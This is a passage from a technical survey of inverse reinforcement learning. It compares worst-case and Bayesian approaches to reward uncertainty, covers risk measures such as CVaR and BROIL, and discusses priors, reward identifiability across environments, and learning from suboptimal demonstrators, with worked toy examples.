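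The two-room animal is a more extreme case. Suppose it is an MCE expert with $\alpha = 1$ and the learner knows its policy exactly. The learner has to plan for the rewired cold room, where "stay" opens the door and "cross" does nothing. The animal's behaviour is consistent with the original reward plus any shaping. But if rewards must lie between 0 and 1, every shaping term that changes the reward pushes at least one entry out of range. The bounds therefore identify the reward exactly, and the uninformativeness is 0.

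Rewards can now lie between −1 and 1. With potentials of $-2/3$ for the cold room and $2/3$ for the warm one, each pull of "cross" in the cold room is worth 1, and pulling it forever beats moving to the warm room by 1. With potentials of 1 and 0, moving to the warm room is better by 2.5. These are the largest advantages either choice can have, so the robust learner moves to the warm room with probability $5/7$ and otherwise pulls "cross" forever. The uninformativeness is $5/7$, or about 0.71. The choice was settled before negative rewards were allowed, but now the learner could lose a substantial amount.

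Any reported value of the uninformativeness should therefore come with the bounds used to compute it and a justification for those bounds. Some applications have a natural limit, such as the largest possible bill when rewards are costs in money. An abstract score may have no such limit, and the learner can then only check whether the robust choice stays the same over several plausible sets of bounds.

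### The price of caution

The other objection in *Generalizing Behavior* is that planning for the worst case can be too conservative. The robust choice depends only on which rewards are feasible, so an unlikely reward counts as much as a likely one. For the pair $(1,0,0)$ and $(1-\Delta,1,0)$ with $\Delta = 1$, the learner tosses a fair coin even if it has strong reasons to believe the first reward is correct.

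This is also an advantage when those reasons are weak. Regan and Boutilier stress that the guarantee holds for every feasible reward and needs no probabilities, which may be hard to obtain and easy to get wrong. The guarantee does require the target reward to be in the feasible set, but a learner that uses probabilities generally needs both that and sound weights on the rewards in the set.

When the probabilities are reliable, however, ignoring them can greatly increase the average loss. Suppose that 95% of people who choose $a_1$ prefer $a_2$ to $a_3$ by a full point, and that the rest prefer $a_3$ by the same amount. In task B, always playing $a_2$ would lose 0.05 on average across these people, while the fair coin would lose 0.5 on average for each of them.

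## The average loss under a probability distribution over rewards

A learner can use a fact such as "95% of people prefer $a_2$" only if it attaches probabilities to rewards. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how to do this with demonstrations. The learner starts with a prior $p(r)$, a distribution that expresses what it believes about the reward before it sees any behaviour. The behavioural model supplies the likelihood, which is the probability that a person with reward $r$ would have acted as observed. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior, the learner's updated distribution. For a Boltzmann chooser and a set $D$ of observed pairs $(s^{(i)}, a^{(i)})$,

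$$p(r \mid D) \;\propto\; p(r)\,\prod_i \frac{\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s^{(i)},a^{(i)}; r)\big)}{\sum_{a}\exp\big(\beta Q^*(s^{(i)},a; r)\big)}.$$

Suppose that in the three-action example the target reward is either $(1,0,0)$ or $(0,1,0)$, with equal prior probability, and that $\beta = 2$. A person with the first reward plays $a_1$ 79% of the time, and a person with the second plays it 11% of the time. Seeing $a_1$ once raises the probability of the first reward from 50% to 88%, and seeing it again raises it to 98%.

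The denominator depends on the reward, so the learner has to keep it. Ramachandran and Amir treat it as part of a constant in their formula for the posterior, and their proof that their sampling method converges quickly relies on this. If the learner dropped the denominator, a choice of $a_1$ would raise the estimate of $r_1$ but give no information about $r_2$ or $r_3$.

As $\beta$ grows, the chooser approaches an optimal expert. The likelihood of seeing $a_1$ approaches 1 for every reward that makes $a_1$ the only best action and 0 for every reward that makes another action better. In the limit, the posterior is the prior restricted to the feasible set. If $(1,0.9,0)$ was twice as probable as $(1,0,0.9)$ under the prior, it is still twice as probable after a thousand demonstrations.

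### Planning with the mean reward

Averaging regret over a whole distribution of rewards looks like a hard problem, but it reduces to ordinary planning because the return is linear in the reward. Let $\bar r = \mathbb{E}[r]$ be the posterior mean. For any policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[J(\pi; r)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\langle \eta^\pi, r\rangle\big] = \langle \eta^\pi, \bar r\rangle = J(\pi; \bar r),$$

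and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}(\pi)] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi'} J(\pi'; r)\Big] - J(\pi; \bar r).$$

The first term is the same for every policy, so the policy that is optimal for the mean reward has the least expected regret. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for the expert's environment. The proof in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) holds for any known transition probabilities, so a learner that moves to a new environment can keep the mean reward and plan again.

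Suppose the prior in the three-action example is uniform over the cube, and an optimal expert always plays $a_1$. The posterior mean of $r_1$ is then the average of the largest of three independent uniform draws between 0 and 1, which is 0.75. Each of the other rewards is uniform between 0 and $r_1$, so its mean is 0.375. In task A the learner plays $a_1$ and loses nothing. In task B the better of $a_2$ and $a_3$ is worth 0.5 on average, while any policy earns 0.375 on average, so the expected regret is 0.125.

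| What the learner knows | Mean reward | Expected regret, task B | Smallest worst-case regret, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An optimal expert always plays $a_1$ | (0.75, 0.375, 0.375) | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| The same, and $r_1 \ge 0.9$ | (0.95, 0.48, 0.48) | 0.159 | 0.5 |
| The same, and $r_2, r_3 \le 0.01$ | (0.50, 0.005, 0.005) | 0.0017 | 0.005 |
| The same, and $r_2 \ge r_3$ | (0.75, 0.5, 0.25) | 0 | 0 |

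In the second row, correct feedback has increased the expected regret, although it can never increase the worst-case loss. The expected regret rises because a high $r_1$ allows a larger gap between $a_2$ and $a_3$. If the learner had instead found out that $r_1$ is below 0.9, its expected regret would have fallen to 0.1125. The two outcomes average to the original 0.125.

The mean reward is enough to choose a policy, but not to judge how much that policy might lose. A learner certain that the reward was $(0.75, 0.375, 0.375)$ would have the same mean reward but an expected regret of 0.

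### The mean or the most probable reward

An alternative is to plan with the single most probable reward. According to Ramachandran and Amir, Ng and Russell's original algorithm does this implicitly when the optimal policy is fully known, returning the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which favours rewards close to zero. Ramachandran and Amir prefer the mean because the posterior usually has several peaks. With a uniform prior and an optimal expert, the posterior has no peak, so all feasible rewards tie as most probable, whether they favour $a_2$ or $a_3$.

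*Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports the objection that the mean includes many rewards that fit the demonstrations badly, so it may lead to a policy that contradicts them. This can happen with noisy choosers. Suppose the target is equally likely to be $(0.1,0,0)$ or $(0,1,0)$, with $\beta = 2$, and the person plays $a_1$ once. The first reward then has a probability of 78%, but the mean reward is about $(0.08, 0.22, 0)$ and favours $a_2$. If the aim is low regret, $a_2$ is the right choice, since it has a 78% chance of losing 0.1 while $a_1$ has a 22% chance of losing 1. (After a second observation of $a_1$, the mean would favour $a_1$.) The objection is sound if the aim is to reproduce what the person does. It does not arise with an optimal expert, because the feasible set is convex and so contains its mean.

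Computing the mean exactly is infeasible in larger problems, so Ramachandran and Amir estimate it with a random walk that visits each reward roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step changes the reward slightly, which rarely changes the optimal policy much, so the algorithm updates the previous policy instead of planning from scratch. In random environments with 10 to 1,000 states, they simulated one demonstrator who had not quite finished learning and another who planned only a limited number of steps ahead. For both, their Bayesian method had substantially lower reward error and policy loss than Ng and Russell's algorithm.

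### Between the average and the worst case

If the learner always plays $a_2$ in task B, its expected regret is 0.125, but its actual regret varies widely. The regret exceeds $x$ with probability $(1-x)^3/2$, so it is zero half the time and more than 0.54 one time in twenty. The 95% value at risk, the loss that the policy stays below with a probability of 95%, is therefore 0.54. Choosing between $a_2$ and $a_3$ with a fair coin gives the same expected regret but lowers the 95% value at risk to 0.32.

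Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the value at risk for any policy from demonstrations:

1. Draw $N$ rewards from the posterior, scaled so that the absolute values of the feature weights add up to 1.
2. Compute the policy's regret under each.
3. Sort the regrets and read off the 95% point, moving a few places higher to allow for sampling error.

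With 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the bound is the 961st smallest regret instead of the 950th. The confidence level accounts only for the error from using a finite sample of rewards, not for a bad prior or behavioural model. The formula also assumes that the samples are independent, although successive steps of a random walk resemble each other.

They tested the method on 200 random nine-by-nine grids with eight types of terrain and unknown costs. For a policy from an existing IRL algorithm, the bound on the 95% value at risk averaged 0.94 after one demonstration, 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine. The bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases. An earlier theoretical guarantee gave bounds of 143, 64 and 48, which are uninformative because no policy in these grids can lose more than 10. It needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

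The method was compared with a worst-case bound on a simulated driving task. The learner saw one demonstration of a driver who changed lanes at random and avoided collisions, and had to rank three policies by an upper bound on each policy's loss.

| Policy | Collisions | Bound on 95% value at risk | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Stays on the road, ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
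| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe policy last because it allows a reward that depends only on lanes, and the safe policy's use of lanes differs most from the demonstrator's. Brown and Niekum take this as evidence that worst-case bounds are too sensitive to unlikely rewards. But their worst case is taken over all rewards of a given size, including those under which the demonstrator was driving badly. If the reward depended only on lanes and penalized the right lane, the demonstrator would not have kept changing into it. The uninformativeness is computed only over feasible rewards, so it would exclude that reward without using probabilities.

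The method also depends on how much the learner trusts the demonstrator, which $\beta$ controls. When demonstrators took a random action 20% of the time, bounds computed with $\beta = 50$ often fell below the true loss, because the learner treated mistakes as evidence of preferences. With $\beta$ above 1 and up to 10, the bounds were reliable and still tighter than the worst-case bound.

Choosing a policy to minimise value at risk is NP-hard, and the measure also ignores how bad the worst 5% of cases are. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, use the conditional value at risk (CVaR) instead, which is the average loss within that worst 5%. In task B it is 0.65 for always playing $a_2$ and 0.36 for the fair coin. Their method, BROIL, combines it with the overall average. Written for a loss $L$, with $\alpha = 0.95$ for the worst 5%, it solves

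$$\min_\pi\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[L] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[L], \qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[L] = \min_{\sigma}\Big(\sigma + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, L - \sigma)\big]\Big).$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the policy for the mean reward. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha$ close to 1, only the worst rewards count, and if $L$ is regret, the solution approaches the minimax-regret policy over the rewards that the posterior allows. In task B, any $\lambda$ below 1 selects the fair coin. With a finite sample of rewards, the problem is a linear program in the occupancy measure and $\sigma$. Brown and colleagues solved instances with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. However, a sample can miss a rare reward under which the loss is very large. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the method to continuous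 states and unknown dynamics.

In one experiment, the owner of an ageing machine can, in each of four states, replace parts at a fairly predictable cost or do nothing, which is cheaper on average but carries a growing risk of a very large bill. The learner has 2,000 rewards sampled from the prior and looks at the worst 1%. It never replaces parts with $\lambda = 1$, while with $\lambda = 0$ it sometimes replaces them in the second and third states and always in the fourth. Intermediate values give up a little expected return for much smaller worst losses.

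In another experiment, a demonstrator crosses white cells and avoids red ones, which doesn't show how bad red is. The policy for the mean reward takes a shortcut through red. At $\lambda = 0$, BROIL avoids red completely if it measures performance relative to the demonstrator. If it measures plain return, it still takes a short route through a red cell, because in some of the worst cases white is nearly as bad as red. Plain return has the same weakness as maximin here, because the rewards that dominate the tail are those under which every policy does badly.

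Brown and colleagues report that BROIL beats a risk-neutral method and a maximin method on both expected return and tail risk. But they measured return and risk over the same posterior samples that BROIL had optimised over, so the comparison doesn't show that BROIL would do better for an actual demonstrator.

### A uniform prior favours some policies

All these numbers depend on the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a learner with no information, a Gaussian or Laplacian prior if most states probably have negligible reward, and a Beta prior if a few goal states have high reward. For adventure games, where neighbouring states tend to have related rewards, they used a prior that included this correlation and estimated the rewards better than with the uninformed priors. *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) places the prior on how close to optimal the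 demonstrator is and derives the distribution over rewards from that.

Lazzati and Metelli, in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that the uniform prior isn't neutral about behaviour, although it appears to be. Their example has two states with two actions each. In $s_1$, action $a_1$ stays and $a_2$ leads to $s_2$. In $s_2$, both actions stay. The reward for each of the four state-action pairs is uniform between −1 and 1, so the cube of possible rewards has a volume of $2^4 = 16$. A prior that was neutral between the four deterministic policies would give each a volume of 4.

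Consider the policy that plays $a_1$ in both states, and write $r_{ij}$ for the reward of action $a_j$ in state $s_i$. The policy is optimal when

$$r_{11} \ge (1-\gamma)\,r_{12} + \gamma\, r_{21} \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{21} \ge r_{22}.$$

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the conditions become $r_{11} \ge r_{21} \ge r_{22}$, while $r_{12}$ can take any value. The volume is

$$2\int_{-1}^{1}\int_{r_{22}}^{1} (1 - r_{21})\, dr_{21}\, dr_{22} = \frac{8}{3}.$$

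The policy therefore has probability $1/6$ instead of $1/4$. This is because $s_2$ offers two chances of a high reward that the agent can collect forever, while staying in $s_1$ offers only one. Before seeing any behaviour, a learner with this prior assigns probability $2/3$ to the expert leaving $s_1$.

Whether this counts as a bias depends on what the learner is meant to be neutral about. If people's rewards were uniform, two thirds of them would leave. Lazzati and Metelli also show that the differences between deterministic policies disappear on average if the transition probabilities are also drawn uniformly, but this does not hold for MCE and Boltzmann experts.

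Their alternative makes every deterministic policy equally likely in the expert's environment. It uses the earlier description of the feasible set, $r(s,a) = V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')] + A(s,a)$, and limits $V$ and $A$ instead of the reward. For an optimal expert with policy $\pi$, each entry of $V$ lies between $-C_1 c_\pi$ and $C_1 c_\pi$, and each free entry of $A$ lies between $-C_2$ and 0. Converting $V$ and $A$ into a reward multiplies volumes by $|\det(I - \gamma P_\pi)|$, so with $n$ states and $k$ actions the volume for $\pi$ is

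$$|\det(I-\gamma P_\pi)|\,(2C_1 c_\pi)^n\, C_2^{\,n(k-1)}.$$

Choosing $c_\pi = |\det(I-\gamma P_\pi)|^{-1/n}$ cancels the determinant and gives every policy the same volume. In the two-state example, the determinant is $(1-\gamma)^2$ for the policies that stay in $s_1$ and $1-\gamma$ for those that leave. Without this correction, the policies that leave would have ten times the volume of those that stay at $\gamma = 0.9$.

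### Reward centroids

The new prior also makes the mean reward, or centroid, easy to calculate. Suppose the expert visits every state. The entries of $V$ are symmetric around 0, so they average to 0. The entries of $A$ are 0 for the expert's actions and average $-C_2/2$ for all others. After shifting and rescaling, the centroid is

$$\bar r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the expert plays } a \text{ in } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

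For an MCE expert the centroid is $\log \pi(a \mid s)$, and for a Boltzmann expert it is $\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)\big)$. The learner can compute these rewards from the demonstrations, so it needs no random walk. If the expert never visits a state, the learner assigns probability $1/k$ to each of the $k$ actions there. In the expert's own environment, planning with the centroid produces a policy that is also optimal for the target reward.

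The MCE centroid can perform poorly in a new environment. For the two-room animal, it is the same short-sighted reward that came from setting $V = 0$. In the rewired cold room, where "cross" does nothing, pulling "cross" forever scores −1.07 under this reward and moving to the warm room scores −1.11, so the learner stays in the cold and loses the whole available return of 1. The assumption that rewards lie between 0 and 1 had identified the animal's reward exactly, so here the arbitrary-looking cube leads to the right policy, unlike the unbiased prior. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge earlier findings that $\log \pi$ can fail in new environments, but defend it as the choice with the least average error when there is no further information.

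Their simulations use ten-by-ten grids in which the arrow actions are reversed in the new environment. An optimal expert moves right for a few steps and stops. The policy for the centroid tries to repeat the expert's actions in the states where the expert took them, much like a policy fitted to the expert's occupancy measure, except that it gives all visited states equal weight. Noisy experts gave similar results. Planning with an arbitrary feasible reward produced behaviour largely unrelated to the expert's. The simulations illustrate what the policies do but do not measure their regret under a known target reward, so they cannot settle whether the expert would have wanted those actions repeated.

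### Priors or bounds

The new priors depend on the environment and the behavioural model, so if they described beliefs, a person's tastes would have to change with the environment. Lazzati and Metelli accept that this looks odd, but reply that they use such a prior only as a tool for choosing a policy and don't assume the target reward came from it. They also prove that a prior that is neutral in the expert's environment can favour some policies in another one.

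Worst-case planning can sacrifice a lot to guard against rewards that hardly anyone has, which is a reason to average instead. However, demonstrations from an optimal expert never change the relative probability of two rewards under which the demonstrated actions are the only optimal ones, so the choice between $a_2$ and $a_3$ in task B depends only on the prior. In their work on robustness, Lazzati and Metelli chose the minimax approach because the learner in that setting has no distribution over rewards. Worst-case planning needs bounds on the reward, and averaging doesn't avoid that problem. A constant prior over all rewards gives an infinite average, and if the uniform prior in task B runs from 0 to 100, the expected regret is 12.5 instead of 0.125.

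The two measures are more closely related than the dispute suggests. Under any prior on the feasible set, the minimax policy's expected regret is at most its worst-case regret, so the best achievable expected regret never exceeds the uninformativeness $I$. For regret, the minimax theorem of game theory adds that some prior reaches this limit:

$$I = \max_{p}\;\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{r \sim p}\big[\text{regret}(\pi; r)\big].$$

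In task B, the least favourable prior puts half its weight on $(1,1,0)$ and half on $(1,0,1)$, and every policy then has an expected regret of $1/2$. Worst-case planning is therefore equivalent to averaging under this prior. The demonstrations support it no better than the uniform prior, but the regret of a learner that uses it cannot exceed the expected regret as long as the target reward is feasible.

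With a uniform prior in task B, the fair coin minimises both the expected and the worst-case regret, so there is no need to choose between them. The two criteria conflict when one action is probably much better, as when 95% of people prefer $a_2$, and then it matters where the 95% came from. A survey of similar people is a good reason to play $a_2$, but if the figure only reflects a prior chosen for convenience, the learner has no evidence that $a_2$ is the safer choice.

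## Combining environments, demonstrators and kinds of feedback

In task B, where the soup has run out, the learner needs to know whether $a_2$ is better than $a_3$. It can find out by taking $a_1$ off the menu and watching the expert choose once, but not by averaging or being cautious.

New feedback shrinks the feasible set exactly when it contradicts at least one reward still in the set. Once the learner knows an expert's policy in one environment, more recordings of that policy cannot shrink the set further, but a different environment, a different demonstrator or a different kind of question might.

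### Choosing environments for an optimal expert

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments in which it watches an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. They separate two sources of ambiguity. The first is any constant added to the reward, and the reward's scale, which no experiment with such an agent can detect and which they regard as only a choice of units. The second arises when two different rewards agree on the best behaviour in every environment tried so far, and a new environment can remove it.

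If the learner can build any environment, it needs surprisingly few. It first runs a tournament to find the best state. In each environment, the learner pairs up the remaining candidates and lets the agent either stay where it is or move to the paired state. The agent settles in the state it prefers, so each environment eliminates half of the candidates. A second tournament finds the worst state.

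Next, the learner makes the best and worst states inescapable. In every other state, the agent can either stay forever or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $p$ and to the best state otherwise. If the best state is worth 1 and the worst 0, the agent stays only if its current state is worth at least $1-p$. The learner can set a different $p$ in each state, so each environment halves the range of possible values for all these states at once. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the learner needs seven environments to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to measure the rest. The number of environments grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$ for $d$ states and precision $\epsilon$.

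Few experimenters can choose environments so freely. When the list of environments is fixed, Amin and Singh choose greedily, each time taking the environment whose least informative outcome would remove the most volume from the feasible set. If the best strategy can guarantee to remove a volume $V_n$ with $n$ environments, the greedy rule removes at least $V_n - \epsilon$ with $n\ln(V_n/\epsilon)$ environments. They tested it on a simulated agent in a ten-by-ten grid where the learner could put up walls. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even the best result from a single maze, over 100 random mazes and ten settings of the learner, had a largest error above 5, half the value of the best cell.

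Because the rule targets volume, it can use environments to learn facts that the application doesn't need, such as the exact value of the soup.

### Two environments for a noisy expert

An MCE expert provides equations instead of inequalities, and two environments are then often enough. Suppose the learner knows the policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ of two MCE experts with the same reward but different transition probabilities, different discount factors or both. The formula of Cao and colleagues then gives two expressions for the reward, one for each expert:

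$$r(s,a) = \alpha\log\pi_i(a\mid s) + v_i(s) - \gamma_i\sum_{s'}P_i(s'\mid s,a)\,v_i(s'), \qquad i = 1,2.$$

Setting them equal removes the reward:

$$v_1(s) - \gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)v_1(s') - v_2(s) + \gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)v_2(s') = \alpha\log\frac{\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)}.$$

With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this is a system of $nk$ linear equations in $2n$ unknowns. One ambiguity always survives. Raising $v_1$ by $c/(1-\gamma_1)$ and $v_2$ by $c/(1-\gamma_2)$ changes nothing on the left, and it corresponds to adding $c$ to the reward everywhere. The rank of the system is therefore at most $2n-1$. If it reaches that number, the value functions and the reward are unique up to this constant, and if it falls short, some other change to the reward is invisible in both environments. Writing $P_i^{a}$ for the transition matrix of action $a$, the condition is

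$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P_1^{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P_2^{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P_1^{a_k} & I-\gamma_2P_2^{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1.$$

(The missing minus sign in the second column doesn't affect the rank.) Cao and colleagues had proved that the reward is recoverable under an equivalent condition that is awkward to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) restated that condition in this form and proved that it is necessary as well as sufficient.

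The two rooms make a small test case, with normal levers in the first environment and the cold room's levers swapped in the second. Both discount factors are $1/2$. Let $x$ be the difference between two candidate solutions for $v_1$, and $y$ the difference for $v_2$. The four equations are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{warm, stay:}\quad & \tfrac12 x_w = \tfrac12 y_w\\
\text{warm, cross:}\quad & x_w - \tfrac12 x_c = y_w - \tfrac12 y_c\\
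\text{cold, stay:}\quad & \tfrac12 x_c = y_c - \tfrac12 y_w\\
\text{cold, cross:}\quad & x_c - \tfrac12 x_w = \tfrac12 y_c.
\end{aligned}$$

The two warm-room equations give $x = y$, and the third then gives $x_c = x_w$. Only a constant remains, so the rank is 3, as required. No data from the first environment could separate the original reward from the shaped one, but the two now predict different behaviour. In the rewired cold room, an MCE animal pulls "cross" 41% of the time with the original reward and 87% with the shaped reward.

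This result is much stronger than an optimal expert allows. Cao and colleagues contrast it with Amin and Singh's result, where the agent must act in a series of chosen environments and its behavior never reveals the scale of its reward.

### Discount factors, deadlines and the weather

A single environment can be enough if the experts differ in patience. Rolland and colleagues show that two different, known discount factors suffice when the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked on top of each other, have rank $n-1$. This means that for any quantity that varies between states, there must be some state where the agent's choice of action affects the quantity's expected next value. The two-room example meets this condition because the levers control whether the animal is warm.

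However, the learner has to know the discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) studies the case where it doesn't. In a toy problem with two experts, every pair of discount factors that the learner might assume had a unique fitting reward, up to a constant. About 40% of these rewards generalised badly to new tasks, so a unique answer is no evidence that the answer is right. With the study's full sets of experts, only the true discount factors could reproduce the experts' behaviour.

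A deadline can also take the place of a second environment. Suppose the MCE animal knows it has two pulls left. On the last pull the future is worth nothing, so the animal's choice rates reveal the difference in reward between the two levers in each room. On the pull before, these rates also depend on how much better it is to end up warm than cold, which supplies the one missing number. Cao and colleagues give general conditions for this to work, provided the reward doesn't change over time. It fails, for example, when the states alternate between two groups whatever the agent does, because adding $c$ to the rewards in one group and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from those in the other then leaves every choice unchanged.

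Some learners instead assume that the reward depends only on the state. A single MCE expert then suffices under the same rank condition as for two discount factors, but the data may refute the assumption. In the two rooms, any reward that depended only on the room would make the animal cross from the cold room as often as it stays in the warm one. It crosses 59% of the time and stays 79% of the time, so no such reward fits.

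The learner can never identify the value of something the agent cannot control. If the reward includes a bonus for sunny days and no action affects the weather, the bonus raises every policy's return equally and changes no choice. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing experts in any number of environments leaves such a bonus undetermined. Economists often meet variables of this kind, such as market prices and customer demand.

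The ambiguity is harmless for planning as long as the agent cannot control the weather. This motivates the weaker question of whether every reward that fits the experts in two environments gives an optimal policy in a third. Adding the third environment to the system brings $n$ new unknowns. If the rank rises by exactly $n$, the new equations only determine the new value function and don't restrict the reward further. Any reward that fits the first two experts then gives an optimal policy in the third environment, and watching an expert there would teach the learner nothing.

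Rolland and colleagues tried this on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent an extra cell. Data from four experts, each facing a different distribution of winds, did not identify the reward, and adding more experts didn't help. But a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal under a new wind distribution. In a model of a firm that invests under random productivity shocks, two environments gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the learner could predict behaviour under much more volatile shocks. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, it became exactly identifiable, including its additive constant.

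### Environments that barely differ

The rank condition is also either met or not, with no degrees in between. Suppose the levers in the cold room are only slightly faulty, and each has the other's effect 1% of the time. The rank is still 3, so the reward is formally identifiable from the normal and the faulty room. But in the faulty room, the animal would pull "cross" 58.5% of the time under the original reward and 58.9% under the shaped reward. It would take about 45,000 observed choices for this gap to reach twice the standard error.

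Errors in the transition probabilities matter as well, since a tiny error can change a rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore look at the second-smallest singular value $\sigma$ of the matrix, which measures how far the system is from losing another dimension. If each estimated transition matrix is within $\epsilon$ of the truth in spectral norm, the true matrix satisfies the rank condition whenever

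$$\sigma > \epsilon\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2).$$

In the two rooms, the right-hand side is $\epsilon$. For the fully swapped levers, $\sigma$ is 0.71, so even rough estimates would be enough. For the 1% fault, $\sigma$ is at most 0.007.

*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) applies this to transfer. For each environment, the changes to the reward that an expert's behaviour cannot reveal form a subspace, the set of all shaping terms. Principal angles compare two subspaces by finding the directions in which they come closest, then the next closest, and so on. Any two of these subspaces share the constant rewards, so the first angle is always zero. The second angle indicates how close they come to sharing anything else. It is 37 degrees for the two rooms with swapped levers and a third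 of a degree with the 1% fault.

A larger second angle provably makes the recovered reward transfer better to a new environment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a sufficiently large angle allows transfer to arbitrary dynamics, whereas a small largest angle guarantees transfer only between similar environments. Similar training environments are therefore enough if the reward will be used in environments like them, but other uses require dissimilar ones. With a single expert and no restriction on the reward, exact transfer fails even for arbitrarily small changes in the dynamics.

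### Demonstrators who make mistakes

Often there is only one environment but several people to observe, and even the suboptimal ones can help. Suppose an optimal expert always plays $a_1$, and a second person always plays $a_2$ but loses at most 0.1 by doing so. Then $r_2$ is at least $r_1 - 0.1$. The feasible share of the cube falls from 0.33 to 0.05, and $a_3$ can beat $a_2$ by at most 0.1. In task B, the uninformativeness drops from $1/2$ to 0.09.

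Riccardo Poiani and colleagues established in 2024 that suboptimal demonstrators shrink the feasible set in this way, but they assume that one demonstrator is optimal. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, who draw the comparison, drop that assumption. Each demonstrator $j$ has an occupancy measure $\eta_j$, here scaled so that its entries sum to 1, and a declared suboptimality $t_j$. The feasible set is the intersection

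$$\mathcal{F} = \bigcap_j \Big\{ r : \max_{\eta}\,\langle \eta, r\rangle - \langle \eta_j, r\rangle \le t_j \Big\},$$

with rewards that are non-negative and sum to 1. It remains a linear program, and a single value function serves for all the demonstrators.

A new demonstrator shrinks this set exactly when their declared suboptimality is smaller than their largest loss under any reward still in the set. Checking this means maximising a convex function, so the paper also gives a simpler sufficient condition. For example, say the earlier demonstrators visited 20 state-action pairs between them, and the new one spends 0.4 of the time on pairs that nobody has visited. One possible reward assigns $1/20$ to each visited pair and 0 to every other pair. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, so it is feasible, but the new one loses $0.4/20 = 0.02$. If the declared suboptimality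 is below 0.02, the new data rule this reward out and the set shrinks. The threshold is small mainly because the rewards must sum to 1. If each reward could instead take any value between 0 and 1, the same argument would give a threshold of 0.4.

A smaller set is not necessarily a set around the right answer. Kim and colleagues measure what is left by the most that the truly optimal policy, with occupancy measure $\eta^*$, could lose under any feasible reward. They bound this gap in two ways, both of which require that the declared levels never exclude the target. The first bound is

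$$\text{gap} \;\le\; \min_{(\eta,\,t)}\big(\|\eta-\eta^*\|_1 + t\big),$$

where $(\eta, t)$ may be any demonstrator or weighted average of demonstrators. For someone who plays $a_1$ 90% of the time, $a_2$ otherwise, and declares 0.1, it gives $0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3$. (The actual gap is 0.11.) If the optimal policy is deterministic, it sits at a corner of the polytope, so an average can come close to it only if some demonstrator does.

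The second bound doesn't need anyone to be nearly optimal. Take a bad reward $\tilde r$, under which the optimal policy would lose more than $\delta$. Suppose there is also a reward $r'$ that makes the optimal policy optimal, and a demonstrator $j$ whose loss under $r'$ is within $\delta$ of the declared limit $t_j$. Demonstrator $j$'s loss under $\tilde r$ is the sum of three parts:

$$\underbrace{\max_\eta\langle \eta-\eta^*,\tilde r\rangle}_{>\,\delta} \;+\; \langle \eta^*-\eta_j,\ \tilde r-r'\rangle \;+\; \underbrace{\langle \eta^*-\eta_j,\ r'\rangle}_{\ge\, t_j-\delta}.$$

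If the middle part is not negative, the total exceeds $t_j$ and the data rule out $\tilde r$. If the learner can find such an $r'$ and $j$ for every bad reward, the gap is at most $\delta$. So a poor demonstrator is useful if the learner knows quite precisely how poor the demonstrator is.

The paper describes this condition as sufficient coverage, but it requires more than every good action appearing somewhere in the data. Suppose there are two meals with two dishes each, where the better dish is worth $1/2$ and the other nothing. One person chooses well at lunch and badly at dinner, and another does the reverse. Each loses $1/4$ on average over the meals and reports this loss. Each would also lose $1/4$ if the values of the dishes were swapped at both meals, so the target reward and its opposite are both feasible. With three meals, a better dish worth $1/3$ at each, and three people who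 each get a different meal wrong, the opposite reward would double everyone's loss from $1/9$ to $2/9$, so the reported losses would exclude it.

### Pooling demonstrators by likelihood or by ranking

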